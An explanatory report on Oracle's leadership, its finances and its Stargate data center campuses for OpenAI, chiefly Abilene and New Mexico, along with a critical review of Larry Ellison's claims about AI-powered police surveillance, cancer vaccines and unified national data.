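# Oracle's leadership and its data centers for OpenAI under Stargate

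## Who runs Oracle, and how it became a Stargate partner

Oracle is an American software and cloud computing company based in Austin, Texas. Larry Ellison co-founded it in 1977, and for most of its history it has made its money from databases, the programs in which banks, hospitals and governments keep their records. It now also builds and runs data centers for AI developers. Its most important customer in that business is OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, which pays to train and run its models on computers that Oracle installs and operates. Much of this work is part of Stargate, a program that OpenAI, the Japanese investment group SoftBank and Oracle announced in January 2025 to build AI data centers, first in the United States.

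Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI), the part of Oracle that does this work, rents out computing power, storage and networking. AI customers mostly want its GPUs, the chips that most AI models train and run on. GPUs draw so much electricity that the industry sizes data centers by the power they can use, in megawatts (MW) or gigawatts (GW). A gigawatt is 1,000 megawatts. Between the end of May and early September 2026, Oracle handed customers 850 MW of AI capacity with more than 300,000 GPUs, according to Kovar (2026), in *Oracle Turns Up The AI Heat With Cloud Infrastructure Boom, Agentic Apps*. That is a little under 3 kilowatts per GPU, including its share of servers, networking and cooling. At that rate, a one-gigawatt campus (a group of data center buildings on one site with a shared power supply) would hold roughly 350,000 GPUs.

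Oracle's fiscal year ends on May 31, so its fiscal 2027 began in June 2026. In fiscal 2026, OCI's revenue grew 77% to $18.1 billion, out of $67.4 billion for the whole company, according to *Oracle gave Larry Ellison and his new co-CEOs nearly $1 billion* (Gerut, 2026). In the quarter that ended on August 31, 2026, OCI brought in $7.4 billion of Oracle's $19.3 billion, according to *甲骨文电话会*, a Chinese account of the results by 龙. OCI's share of revenue rose from 27% for the year to 38% for the quarter. Over fiscal 2026, Oracle's remaining performance obligations (RPO), the revenue that customers have contracted for and Oracle has not yet earned, grew from $138 billion to $638 billion.

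This is odd for a company that came late to the cloud. Amazon began renting out computing power in 2006. Oracle's present cloud dates from about 2014, when Clay Magouyrk left Amazon Web Services to help found it as an engineer. Oracle says AI developers came to it anyway for technical reasons. Training a large model means spreading one calculation over thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange intermediate results, and a slow connection anywhere holds up the rest. Oracle links its GPUs with networking that lets one machine read another's memory without involving that machine's processor. It also rents "bare metal" servers, which customers don't share. In June 2024, Oracle advertised clusters of up to 64,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips and listed xAI, MosaicML and Together AI among its users (Oracle, 2024). Ellison called the result "the world's fastest and most cost-effective AI infrastructure",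 but Oracle published no benchmark with the claim.

Scarcity probably mattered at least as much. A developer that cannot get enough GPUs from its usual supplier has little reason to care that Oracle arrived late. Two years after Ellison's boast, Magouyrk was still telling analysts that "there's still a massively higher demand than there is supply" (Millward, 2026, *Oracle Q4 Earnings*). Oracle has also made itself easy to buy from. In December 2025, after Oracle sold the chip designer Ampere, Ellison announced a policy of "chip neutrality", under which Oracle would keep buying Nvidia's latest GPUs but be ready to install whatever chips its customers preferred.

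### The people in charge

Ellison was chief executive for more than three decades, until 2014, according to SiliconANGLE's *Oracle appoints Clay Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia co-CEOs amid AI growth* (2025). He has since been chairman and chief technology officer. Those titles give him a say over strategy and engineering, but his authority comes at least as much from his shares.

Ellison held 1,158,232,353 shares, or 40.3% of Oracle, as of July 2025, according to CapEdge's *Oracle Corporation Insider Ownership*, a compilation of filings. His percentage has almost certainly fallen since. Oracle (2026) reported 2.88 billion shares outstanding in June 2026, so the same holding would have been about 40.2% of the company. Over the summer, Oracle sold about 142 million new shares at $141 each, raising $20 billion. By mid-November it had 3.118 billion shares outstanding, according to Benzinga. If Ellison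 still holds as many shares as he did in 2025, his stake is now about 37%. He does not appear to have sold many, since Benzinga lists all insiders' combined holdings as 1.165 billion shares, slightly more than he alone held in 2025.

A stake of that size carries more voting power than it seems to, because many shareholders never vote. At the November 2025 annual meeting, shareholders cast about 2.35 billion votes on Ellison's own board seat, according to Oracle's filed results. His shares would have made up 49% of them. A year later, his shares secured approval of the company's executive pay in an advisory vote, Dobler (2026) reported in *Larry Ellisons Aktien sichern Oracle das Ja zur Managervergütung*. To change Oracle's course against Ellison's wishes, his opponents would need the support of nearly every other voting shareholder.

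Safra Catz served longer as chief executive than anyone else since Ellison. She joined Oracle in 1999, served twice as finance chief, became co-chief executive with Mark Hurd in 2014 and held the job alone after Hurd's death in 2019, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle names Magouyrk and Sicilia co-CEOs as Catz moves to Vice Chair* (2025). On September 22, 2025, Oracle promoted both Magouyrk and Mike Sicilia to chief executive to succeed her. Catz became executive vice chair of the board and still held that post in September 2026, as Gerut noted.

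Oracle (2025) presented the change as a handover made while the company was doing well. Catz said it was the right time to pass the job to "the next generation of capable executives". Ellison supported the choice of successors mainly by pointing to their work on AI. He said that Magouyrk and Sicilia had committed Oracle's infrastructure and applications businesses to AI a few years earlier, and that the decision was succeeding. He also cited Magouyrk's record in running a large, fast-growing cloud business and Sicilia's in rebuilding Oracle's industry software with AI. Fortune (2025) reported that Catz told analysts "It is absolutely time", and noted that she was 63, Sicilia 54 and Magouyrk 39. These statements don't fully explain why Oracle wanted two chief executives, but Catz and Hurd had shared the job before, and the new pair's careers already matched the division between the company's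 two main businesses.

Magouyrk, who was president of OCI before his promotion, is responsible for infrastructure, including the data centers for OpenAI. Sicilia oversees applications, the software that companies use to run their finances, hospitals, hotels or shops. He came to Oracle when it bought Primavera Systems and later led the division that makes software for particular industries, including health care and banking.

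Their pay suggests that Magouyrk and Sicilia are equals only on paper. By Gerut's account, Magouyrk's promotion came with stock options worth $621.7 million when granted, and Sicilia's with options worth $248.7 million. (Oracle uses a different valuation method, which puts the combined awards to the two men and Ellison at $400 million, compared with $988 million under the usual method.) Oracle attributed the size of the awards to competition for experienced cloud and AI leaders, which is consistent with the larger award going to Magouyrk, who builds data centers. Neither executive could have profited from the options on September 25, 2026, because they carry the right to buy shares at $308 and the stock closed that day at $137.

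Hilary Maxson became chief financial officer on April 6, 2026, taking over from Doug Kehring, who had run the finance organization for six months. Oracle hired her from Schneider Electric, a maker of electrical equipment whose customers include data centers, where she had been group finance chief (Oracle, 2026). Before that she spent 12 years at the power company AES. Her background is unusual for a software company but suits Oracle's data center work. She reports to Magouyrk, the executive responsible for most of the spending she must finance.

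These newer leaders now do most of the public talking about the buildout. Ellison used to speak regularly on Oracle's quarterly calls with analysts, and Millward called it "a rarity" when he made no comments on the June 10, 2026 call. He didn't speak on the September 10 call either. In the transcript that 龙 published, the head of investor relations introduces only Sicilia, Magouyrk and Maxson from the company. Magouyrk answered the questions about late data centers in New Mexico and Wisconsin, Maxson explained the spending, and Sicilia kept to applications. Ellison's silence on these calls shows little about his influence, since he is chairman and chief technology officer and holds more than a third of the shares. His statements about AI elsewhere have also drawn plenty of attention. But Magouyrk is the best source for facts about what Oracle has built and when the rest will be ready.

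### From spare capacity to Stargate

Oracle's work for OpenAI started small, through Microsoft, which was then OpenAI's main supplier of computing. On June 11, 2024, Oracle announced that the three companies would extend Azure, Microsoft's cloud platform, onto Oracle Cloud Infrastructure (OCI) to give OpenAI more capacity. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the arrangement would let OpenAI "continue to scale". Oracle did not disclose the amount of capacity or the price.

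The deal gave Oracle extra work from OpenAI, but not the most demanding work. OpenAI soon clarified that it would keep training its frontier models, meaning its most advanced ones, in Microsoft's cloud, The Decoder reported. That had changed by September 2026, when Magouyrk told analysts that OpenAI had trained its new model GPT-6 Astra at Oracle's campus in Abilene, Texas.

President Trump announced Stargate in the Roosevelt Room of the White House on January 21, 2025, the day after his inauguration. Altman, Ellison and Masayoshi Son, the head of SoftBank, appeared with him, and a photograph in Nolan (2025) shows the four together. Trump called the venture "the largest AI infrastructure project in history", according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank to invest $500B in US AI infrastructure* (2025).

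OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025) describes Stargate as a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in AI infrastructure for OpenAI in the United States, and that would begin deploying $100 billion "immediately". The four years would end in early 2029, but the partners did not say when they would finish spending the $100 billion. The first equity was to come from SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an investment firm from Abu Dhabi. The partners did not say how much of either sum each investor would contribute, so the announcement does not commit Oracle to a particular share of the $500 billion.

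The partners gave SoftBank financial responsibility, with Son as chairman, and OpenAI operational responsibility. Oracle was both an investor and a technology partner, and would work with Nvidia and OpenAI to build and operate the computing system. Microsoft and the chip designer Arm were also technology partners, and OpenAI said it would keep increasing its use of Azure. Construction had already begun in Texas.

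### What each partner has done since

Oracle's part is the easiest to check because it consists of buildings and machines. By September 2026 it had delivered six of the eight buildings at Abilene, with 618 MW of capacity, according to Kovar. Oracle said in a November 23 statement that the campus was "nearly complete". The company has also taken on more of the financing than the 2025 division of roles suggested. SoftBank had financial responsibility for Stargate, but Oracle made $55.7 billion in capital expenditures in fiscal 2026 and sold $43 billion of bonds, according to Gerut. That money serves all of Oracle's customers, so the figures don't show how much Stargate alone has cost.

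OpenAI has become the tenant the program needed. It signed a contract with Oracle reportedly worth about $300 billion and has used Abilene for its most advanced work. The two companies have since begun working together outside data centers. At a conference in Las Vegas on October 27, 2026, Oracle (2026) announced a collaboration with OpenAI on the software that companies use to run their operations.

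SoftBank's role includes construction as well as finance, and its Ohio project for OpenAI does not involve Oracle. On August 17, 2026, OpenAI announced a 20-year lease on a data center campus in Ohio, on the grounds of a former uranium processing plant. Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy* that SB Energy, a SoftBank unit that develops data centers and power plants, is leading the construction and will own and operate the site. OpenAI expects at least 10 GW of new energy infrastructure to support the campus. SB Energy plans a $33 billion power plant and $4.2 billion of transmission lines to connect it.

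Nvidia does much to make the Ohio lease possible by backing the first 4.25 GW of data center capacity with its own credit and buying a $1.5 billion stake in SB Energy. It has also reportedly agreed to cover SB Energy's losses if OpenAI abandons the lease and no other tenant can be found, including a shortfall of up to $105 billion if the site has to be sold. Oracle has no role in the arrangement as Deutscher describes it. OpenAI is leasing directly from the site's owner, whereas at Abilene it gets a working computing service from Oracle.

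The lease therefore points to a long-term risk for Oracle more than an immediate one. The Ohio site is far behind Abilene, where Oracle already has most of a campus running. OpenAI expects Ohio's first 800 MW in 2028 and construction to continue through 2032. Until then, it will have to get its computing elsewhere. But OpenAI has shown that it can secure a very large site with a different landlord and a chipmaker's guarantee, so Oracle cannot count on building whatever OpenAI needs next.

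## What Larry Ellison has said about AI and surveillance

Ellison made his best-known remark about AI while pitching Oracle to investors at the company's yearly meeting for financial analysts on September 12, 2024. He took questions in a session whose replay runs 1 hour and 14 minutes (Oracle, 2024), and spent about five of those minutes on what Oracle could do for police forces and schools. "Citizens will be on their best behavior," he said, "because we're constantly recording and reporting" what goes on.

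Most people saw that line out of context. In the transcript of the passage in 404 Media's *Larry Ellison's AI-Powered Surveillance Dystopia Is Already Here*, the sentence before it is about officers: "The police would be on their best behavior". Just before that, Ellison had brought up a case in Memphis in which five officers, he said, "basically beat to death another citizen". He argued that this couldn't happen under Oracle's system because everyone at headquarters would see it live. The line was therefore an aside in an argument about police violence, but he meant it. Other parts of the pitch were plainly about watching the public, and Ellison was in favor of all of it. TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Oracle co-founder Larry Ellison* presents the line as "a dire warning on the erosion of privacy", which is the opposite of his view.

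### How the system would work

Ellison's body camera has two lenses on an officer's vest, attached to a smartphone. He put its cost at $70 and guessed that a normal one costs $7,000. It records all the time. An officer can ask Oracle for privacy during a bathroom break or lunch, but Ellison said, "The truth is, we don't really turn it off." Oracle keeps that video and lets nobody see it without a court order. Video also goes to police headquarters, where AI monitors it instead of people. If the AI detects something like the Memphis beating, it sounds an alarm and alerts a supervisor. Ellison did not make clear whether the AI would also monitor the "private" video.

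The other equipment was aimed more at the public:

| Equipment | Whose conduct it records | What the AI would flag | Who would be told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Body cameras | Officers, and everyone they meet | Violence by officers | The chief, the sheriff or another supervisor |
| Police car cameras | Officers and the public | Not specified | Not specified |
| School cameras | The public | People who don't belong on campus | "Someone" |
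| Drones | The public | Forest fires and anyone near them; drones would also follow cars in place of police chases | Not specified |

Ellison specified which offense by a police officer would set off an alarm and who would receive it. He was much vaguer about citizens, though he promised that the recording would change how they behave. Some later accounts described a larger system than he had. A year after the remarks, Fortune (2025) listed cameras on car dashboards and front doors. In 404 Media's transcript, Ellison doesn't mention front-door cameras, and the cars appear to be police cars.

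Ellison's pitch mixed product claims with predictions and opinions. He claimed, "We completely redesigned body cameras," predicted, "Every police officer is going to be supervised at all times," and advised police forces, "You shouldn't have high-speed chases with cars." Oracle does sell a connected body camera. An Oracle product manager told the trade site Police1 that once a deputy finishes a call, the video is "already in the cloud and attached to the incident", which spares rural deputies a trip to a docking station. Software that judges a deputy's conduct as it happens would do much more than that, and it is unclear whether any police force has bought such software from Oracle.

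### The case for constant recording, and the objections

The problem Ellison points to is real. American police departments began buying body cameras in earnest after an officer killed Michael Brown in Ferguson, Missouri, in 2014. Most of the millions of hours of video recorded since then goes unwatched, according to MIT Technology Review's *AI was supposed to make police bodycams better. What happened?* (2024). Software can help. In one case MIT Technology Review describes, a defense lawyer credited a program called JusticeText with stopping a trial. The judge dismissed the charges because an investigator's actions had irreparably harmed the defense. But that software helped someone outside the police, while the alarm Ellison proposes would go to the police chief. 404 Media also objected that Oracle, a private company, would hold and analyze the footage.

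404 Media noted that researchers have found no consistent effect of cameras on police conduct, partly because officers filmed committing brutality often escape severe consequences. Hetzner (2024), in *Larry Ellison predicts rise of the modern surveillance state*, gave the recent example of a Miami-Dade officer whose colleagues' body cameras recorded him using excessive force while arresting the football player Tyreek Hill. Ellison could fairly reply that nobody was monitoring the cameras in such cases and that an immediate alarm would make a difference, but he offered no trial of live monitoring as evidence.

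AI monitoring would also make mistakes. Even a very accurate system, with one false alarm per 1,000 hours of video, would raise eight false alarms a day for a force with 1,000 officers on eight-hour shifts. A supervisor can check the video and dismiss a false alarm about an officer, but one about a citizen may send armed police to the wrong person. 404 Media listed errors by existing products: school scanners that mistook notebooks for weapons and missed actual weapons, and facial recognition that misidentified Black men.

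In Police1's *AI in policing*, Philip Lukens, a former police chief in Nebraska, agreed with Ellison that AI can take over much of a department's back-office work. He also accepted that drones arrive faster than cars, though officers still have to follow. But he objected that AI trained on records from heavily policed neighborhoods may keep sending police back to them. Many departments let members of the public ask an officer to turn off the camera, and he warned that a camera that kept recording after it appeared to be off would betray their trust.

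Lukens also warned of a chilling effect, in which people change what they do out of fear. Ellison promised that constant recording would change how people behave, but he presented this as a benefit. They disagree mainly about whether people would change only criminal behavior. The way police already use drones suggests that other behavior might change too. 404 Media cited flights over homeless encampments, house parties and a person bouncing a ball against a garage.

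Hetzner compared Ellison's vision to China's social credit system and asked Oracle for clarification, but got no response. The comparison goes further than the transcript supports, since Ellison proposed no scores or penalties for citizens. The American Civil Liberties Union's *Surveillance Profits and the Police* (2026) raises a more concrete worry about companies that want to run all of a police force's technology, such as Axon, Flock and Motorola Solutions. It likens such a platform to a computer's operating system, which can see and control what every app does. A department that relied on Oracle for its cameras, storage and alarms would be in much the same position, and would find it hard to switch to another vendor.

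### Cancer vaccines and national databases

At the White House announcement of Stargate in January 2025, Ellison said AI could find cancer early from a blood test because tumors shed fragments into the blood. He said doctors could then sequence the tumor's genes and design a vaccine for that patient. Fox Business' *Trump's AI deal fueling early cancer detection* quotes him as saying robots would make the vaccine "in about 48 hours".

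The 48 hours cover only making the vaccine, not the trials that would have to show that it works. Business Today (2025) missed this distinction when it reported that AI could make a vaccine "available" to each person in that time. The Fox Business headline also ties the medical claims to the Stargate deal, though the deal was for data centers. Ellison predicted that such computing could lead to early detection and personal vaccines.

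On February 12, 2025, Tony Blair, the former British prime minister, interviewed Ellison by video link at the World Governments Summit in Dubai. "We need to unify all of the national data," Ellison told governments, calling this "the missing link". For health care, he wanted to combine diagnostic data, electronic health records and genomic data, according to The Sociable. Agriculture, infrastructure, procurement and border data would go into the same database, according to Bloomberg Law's *Oracle’s Ellison Calls for Governments to Unify Data to Feed AI* (2025).

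Ellison's advice to unify national data was for governments in general, although *Larry Ellison wants the U.S. to ‘unify all the national data’* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) framed it as a plan for the United States. Bloomberg Law reported that he named Britain and the United Arab Emirates as countries with rich population data. He argued that an AI model can't answer questions about a country if the relevant records sit in separate systems that it can't read, and this time he wasn't talking about cameras. Pascal Soriot, the head of the drugmaker AstraZeneca, also warned of fragmented data at the summit, according to Arab News' *Governments need centralized AI centers with accurate data for better public services* (2025).

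Ellison said that officials could then "ask whatever question you like". This would be useful to a health ministry that wanted to know where diabetes is rising, but another ministry could use the same database to match people's illnesses to their border crossings unless law and access controls prevented it. Ellison did call for security, and World Governments Summit's *Oracle CTO* (2025) reports that he wanted the data in "sovereign" data centers, meaning ones under the country's own control. These would protect citizens from foreign governments but would not stop their own government from misusing the data.

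Gizmodo pointed out that Ellison, who urges governments to pool their data, also sells databases. That doesn't make him wrong, but Oracle's own products cast some doubt on whether countries need to move everything into one place. Ellison's slides for Oracle's 2025 analyst meeting (Oracle, 2025) describe retrieval-augmented generation. Oracle's software turns each record into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user asks a question, the software finds the records with the closest numbers and passes them to the AI model, which uses them in its answer. According to the slides, the records can stay in other companies' databases or in Amazon's cloud. A government could therefore get much of what Ellison promised without merging its archives, though it would still need a central index, which Oracle could sell it.

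### The AI World keynotes

Ellison explained the commercial side of this in his keynote at Oracle's AI World conference in Las Vegas on October 14, 2025. He said developers train their models on public data, but the models reach their full value only when they can also use private data. Oracle mattered, he said, because "most of the world's high value data is already in an Oracle database". According to the transcript in *Oracle at AI World 2025* (2025), he insisted that customers' data would stay private while the models reasoned over it. He was selling Oracle's AI Data Platform, which lets customers connect a model of their choice to their own records.

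Ellison said that day that AI was "the highest value technology we have ever seen by far" and predicted that robots would become better surgeons than the best doctors. His example was a skin cancer operation in which a surgeon removes a thin layer of tissue, checks it under a microscope and repeats until no cancer is left. A robot that could see individual cells would not have to stop and check. He also wanted biometric identification to replace passwords, and cheap devices to monitor patients continuously. He said some people expect AI to replace all human beings, but "I don't think that's true".

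A year later, on October 27, 2026, Ellison predicted that most cancers would be gone in "five to 10 years" (Nagraj, 2026, *AI will bring in universal income and everyone will get wealthier*). Writing for the Israeli news site ynet, אור-אל (2026) cautioned in *רוב סוגי הסרטן ייעלמו בתוך 10 שנים* that this is Ellison's own forecast, not a medical consensus. Ellison told the audience that he cares about the subject because his mother died of cancer during his first year at the University of Illinois. He based his prediction partly on the claims that AI would speed up drug discovery and that Oracle's systems would let patients join clinical trials from anywhere. Neither makes a five-year date likely for a group of diseases as varied as cancer.

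Ellison also predicted that robots would do much of today's work and that governments would tax the value they produce to pay everyone a "Universal High Income". אור-אל reported in a second article that he reasoned that if labor makes up 80% of the cost of a house, robot builders could cut the cost by 80%. The saving would be that large only if the robots were free, but buying, powering and repairing them would cost money, and the tax that funds the high income would add to their cost.

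*Larry Ellison’s AI pitch to Epic hospitals* (Bruce, 2026) describes the same keynote as a sales pitch to hospitals that use Epic, Oracle's main rival in medical records. Ellison was unusually modest about Oracle's software ("Maybe ours is better. Maybe ours isn't"). But one product comes close to what he had urged governments to do in Dubai. *Larry Ellison Says Oracle Health Modules Plug Into Epic* (Smith, 2026) describes a patient portal that would work across hospitals and rival record systems, starting in the United States, and eventually hold records for the whole population. Officials would see anonymized totals, such as the number of free hospital rooms, which Ellison said would have helped during COVID. This is much narrower than letting officials ask anything they like, but the totals would come from individual records, so patients' privacy would depend on who can access those records.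 Ellison said the portal would reach early adopters in November 2026.

Sam Altman, a guest at the conference, warned that the road to such a future is full of dangers, according to אור-אל. Oracle's executives discussed more immediate concerns. Sicilia questioned whether all of today's work would remain "necessary" (Hale, 2026, *Oracle co-CEO Mike Sicilia questions whether all of today's work will be 'necessary'*). Oracle also showed Fusion Claw, software that limits what AI agents can do on an employee's behalf. For example, an agent working for an employee who may approve payments of up to $100,000 has the same limit, and is supposed to stop and ask a person about anything larger. Neither אור-אל nor Smith, in their reports from the conference, mentioned Ellison or either co-chief executive taking a position on catastrophic AI risk or on the calls in 2026 to slow the development of the most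 advanced models.

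## Abilene and the campuses that followed

Oracle has five campuses under way for OpenAI. *Oracle AI Infrastructure in 2026 and Our Commitment to Local Communities* (Pitcock, 2026) lists them as Abilene and Shackelford County in Texas, Doña Ana County in New Mexico, Port Washington in Wisconsin and Saline Township in Michigan. By early September 2026, Oracle had delivered computers to OpenAI only at Abilene. Abilene is also the easiest campus to check from outside, because satellite images and building permits show roughly when each part was ready.

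### Who does what at Abilene

Four companies share the work. Lancium owns the land and is responsible for the power infrastructure, according to Parsers VC's *Texas AI Factory "Stargate" Secures Massive Funding Boost*. Crusoe, a data center developer, builds and owns the data centers. Oracle rents them, installs its own GPUs and operates the computers. OpenAI uses the computers and pays Oracle for them, although w.media's *Crusoe tops off final AI data center in Abilene, Texas* (2025) describes the campus as leased to both Oracle and OpenAI.

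Under this arrangement, Oracle's schedule depends partly on other companies. According to *Oracle insists its $300B contract with OpenAI is on schedule*, Oracle can start installing computers only when a building's shell is complete and its power and plumbing work. The arrangement also lets Crusoe and Lancium offer neighboring land to anyone, including Oracle's competitors.

The campus has eight buildings on about 1,100 acres, with up to 4 million square feet of floor space, according to a fact sheet from Oracle (2025). Building it took up to 9,000 workers on site, according to *Facts About Construction Safety in Abilene* (Souders, 2026). In its fact sheet, Oracle promised far fewer permanent jobs, nearly 1,700, including those at a nearby expansion. The city gains more from taxes. Crusoe (2026) expects the eight buildings to bring in tax revenue equal to up to 32% of what Abilene budgeted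 for property tax revenue in fiscal 2025.

### Construction since 2024

Land clearing began in May 2024, according to *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a timeline that the research group Epoch AI bases on satellite images, regulatory filings and company statements. Oracle began delivering racks of Nvidia's GB200 chips in June 2025, and on September 30 Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase, which consists of two buildings, was running. w.media counts both buildings as operational from September, but Epoch AI dates the start of operations at the second to December because an image from September 26 still shows trucks and construction equipment around it.

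| Buildings | Estimated start of operation | Total power for computers | Estimated total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | September 26, 2025 | 103 MW | $3.9 billion |
| 2 | December 24, 2025 | 206 MW | $7.8 billion |
| 3 and 4 | May 23, 2026 | 412 MW | $15.6 billion |
| 5 and 6 | September 10, 2026 | 618 MW | $23.4 billion |
| 7 and 8 | November 1, 2026 | 824 MW | $31.2 billion |

The November date is the least certain. Epoch AI noticed that Building 8 looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had seven months before it opened, so it added seven months. This method may give dates that are a little early. Epoch AI estimated that half the campus was operating by May 23, but on June 10 Magouyrk said Oracle had delivered 42% of it, according to The Next Web. On November 20, Oracle still called the campus "nearly complete", which suggests that part of the last two buildings remained unfinished.

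Abilene is about half a year behind the earlier of two completion dates given in March 2026 for its six remaining buildings. Tom's Hardware's *Oracle and OpenAI's Abilene expansion saga detailed* (2026) gave mid-2026, and later that month Crusoe gave the end of 2026. Oracle insisted at the time that the site was on schedule, but by the middle of the year it had delivered less than half of it. Oracle also narrowly missed the target it set in June. It had said that Abilene would be more than three-quarters complete within 90 days, Babu and Nellis reported, but three months later it had delivered exactly 75%. Still, going from bare land to roughly 800 MW of computing in two and a half years is fast by ordinary construction standards.

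### Power and cooling

Crusoe gives the campus's capacity as 1.2 GW. Epoch AI's total of 824 MW covers only "IT power", the electricity available to the computers. Most of the difference probably goes to cooling, power conversion losses, and reserve capacity.

The electricity comes partly from the Texas grid. A 200 MW substation, which dates from 2022 and was expanded in 2024, was enough for the first two buildings. The other six needed a new 1 GW substation, which Epoch AI judged from satellite images to be complete by late July 2026. A gas-fired power plant beside Building 2 had five turbines in September 2025, with five more under construction, and looked finished the following March. The two substations together match the campus's full 1.2 GW, but their rating doesn't guarantee that the grid can always supply that much, so the turbines are probably there to supplement the grid or back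 it up.

Oracle cools the chips with liquid in a closed loop. The liquid carries heat from the computers to chillers outside, which release the heat into the air, and then returns to the chips. Many older data centers evaporate water instead, which uses less electricity but much more water. Oracle's *AI Data Centers* compares water use at the company's largest AI sites to that of a typical office building.

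That comparison leaves out the water that power plants use to generate the extra electricity. Another drawback of liquid cooling is that the computers can't run for long without it. Tom's Hardware reported that winter weather in early 2026 damaged or disrupted part of the cooling equipment and took "several buildings" offline for days. Epoch AI estimates that only two buildings were fully operational then, so the outage may have affected everything OpenAI was using at Abilene, or "several" may include buildings that Oracle was still testing.

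### What Oracle has delivered

Oracle (2026) reported delivering more than 300,000 GPUs in the quarter that ended in August. Magouyrk said 131,000 of them were at Abilene, according to Constellation Research's *Oracle Q1 strong and so is capital expenditures*.

The quarter's 850 MW is about 2.8 kilowatts per GPU, including each GPU's share of the equipment around it. The figure seems to include cooling at some sites but not others. At Abilene, the share of capacity that Oracle had delivered rose from 42% to 75% over the summer. That increase is a third of 824 MW, or about 270 MW, which is only 2.1 kilowatts for each of the 131,000 GPUs. The rest of Oracle's deliveries average about 3.4 kilowatts per GPU. Perhaps Oracle counts cooling in the power figures for its other sites and not for Abilene, or perhaps the other sites have different equipment. Oracle's results don't define a delivered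 megawatt, so the company-wide figure is useful only for rough estimates.

The GPU counts for Abilene are more consistent. Glenn Lockwood's notes on the project give up to 50,000 GPUs per building, or about 100,000 for the first two. Magouyrk said the 131,000 GPUs were 1.9 times the previous quarter's deliveries, so that quarter's total was about 69,000. Together, the three figures come to about 300,000 GPUs in six buildings, or about 50,000 in each. The finished campus should hold about 400,000.

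Epoch AI thinks the GPUs at Abilene are a mix of Nvidia's B200 and B300 chips, both from the Blackwell generation. It estimates that the whole campus has the computing power of 1.02 million H100s, the Nvidia chip on which developers trained many of the leading models of 2023 and 2024. That is about two and a half H100s per GPU.

OpenAI has put this capacity to use quickly. Magouyrk said that OpenAI's acceptance tests for newly installed systems now take only 24 hours. By September 10, when he spoke, OpenAI had already released GPT-6 Astra, the model it trained at Abilene, so it must have done most of the training before Oracle finished delivering the fifth and sixth buildings. Neither company has said how many of the GPUs the training used.

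### The expansion that OpenAI dropped

Oracle and OpenAI had also discussed adding 600 MW next to the eight buildings. On March 6, 2026, Bloomberg reported that they had dropped the idea. Three days later, Oracle called the coverage "false and incorrect" and defended the existing campus and its wider 4.5 GW agreement with OpenAI, but it never said that the expansion was going ahead. Sachin Katti, who is responsible for expanding OpenAI's computing, said that the company had considered enlarging the Abilene campus but chose to put the capacity elsewhere. Bloomberg was therefore right about the expansion, but some later headlines wrongly suggested that the existing campus was in doubt.

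Tom's Hardware collects several explanations, including failed financing negotiations and the winter outage. The most convincing is The Information's report that the expansion site would have no power for about a year. Tom's Hardware adds that by then OpenAI would have been paying for Blackwell chips even though Nvidia's next generation, Vera Rubin, was already on sale. This doesn't quite follow, since Oracle could have ordered Vera Rubin chips for buildings that opened later. But a year's wait is reason enough to look elsewhere if another site can have power sooner.

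Crusoe then needed a new tenant. Nvidia reportedly paid it a $150 million deposit to hold the space and approached Meta about a lease, to keep out chips from its rival AMD. Instead, on March 27, Crusoe announced a 900 MW campus for Microsoft on adjacent land. It will have two buildings, each with 336 MW for computers, and an on-site power plant, gas or otherwise, large enough to supply the full 900 MW. Crusoe expects to power up the first building in mid-2027. Crusoe didn't mention the 600 MW plan in its announcement, so the plots may not be identical, but Microsoft has taken the expansion at Abilene that Oracle and OpenAI gave up. Oracle and OpenAI will have 1.2 GW of the 2.1 GW that Crusoe now plans there.

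### Shackelford County and Saline Township

The Shackelford County campus is next. In June 2026 it had 115 MW of power connected, and *While Oracle Will Rake in Big Bucks on AI* forecast the first computers there for the first half of 2027. Oracle now expects them sooner. In its November 20 statement, the company said the campus had all its permits and that Oracle would hand over Vera Rubin racks there in "the coming weeks".

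Magouyrk had told analysts in September that customers would get their first Vera Rubin systems in the quarter ending November 30. If he meant the systems at Shackelford, Oracle had little time left to meet that deadline.

Oracle also reports steady progress at Saline Township in Michigan, where it is working with the developer Related Digital. According to its *AI Data Centers* page, the first computing building is fully enclosed, all 18 transmission towers are complete, and the main electrical systems are being installed and tested. Under the June schedule, equipment was due to arrive in the second half of 2027, which leaves some time for those tests.

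### Project Jupiter in New Mexico

The Doña Ana County campus, called Project Jupiter, is much larger and has had much more trouble. It is designed for 2.45 GW, about twice Abilene's total. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico* projects that it will have the computing power of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, five times as much as Abilene.

Oracle plans to power all this on site. The original design used gas turbines and diesel generators, but in April 2026 Oracle switched to fuel cells from Bloom Energy, which generate electricity from natural gas through a chemical reaction instead of by burning it. The fuel cells avoid most of the nitrogen oxides that turbines emit and need little water, but they still emit carbon dioxide. *Project Jupiter air permit hearing set for October in Sunland Park* (D'Ammassa, 2026) put the projected greenhouse gas emissions at 10.1 million tons a year,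 twice those of Albuquerque.

The plan needs a state air quality permit and a gas pipeline, and Oracle was still waiting for both in October. State Land Commissioner Stephanie Garcia Richard has twice refused to let Energy Transfer run the pipeline across state trust land. She cited environmental concerns and the small revenue the state would earn, according to D'Ammassa's *NM land commissioner blocks Project Jupiter pipeline again* (2026). The pipeline's expected completion has slipped from August 2026 to February 2027. Nexithon Technologies' *Oracle's 2.45 GW Data Center Is Waiting on a 17-Mile Pipeline* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Oracle may truck in gas, as it already does near Salt Lake City at about four times the price of pipeline gas.

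Trucks would not solve the permit problem. Lawmakers and community groups oppose the permit, and protesters gathered outside the Environment Department in Santa Fe in August, according to Ceballos's *Project Jupiter in New Mexico* (2026), written for the campaign group Earthworks. In September, the state's Supreme Court rejected two challenges from opponents and let the permitting process resume, according to KSFR's *New Mexico Supreme Court rejects 2 Project Jupiter challenges* (2026). But Searchlight New Mexico's *Environment Department emails raise questions about Project Jupiter emissions* (2026) reported that department staff had noticed some estimates of pollutant concentrations doubled in newer modeling.

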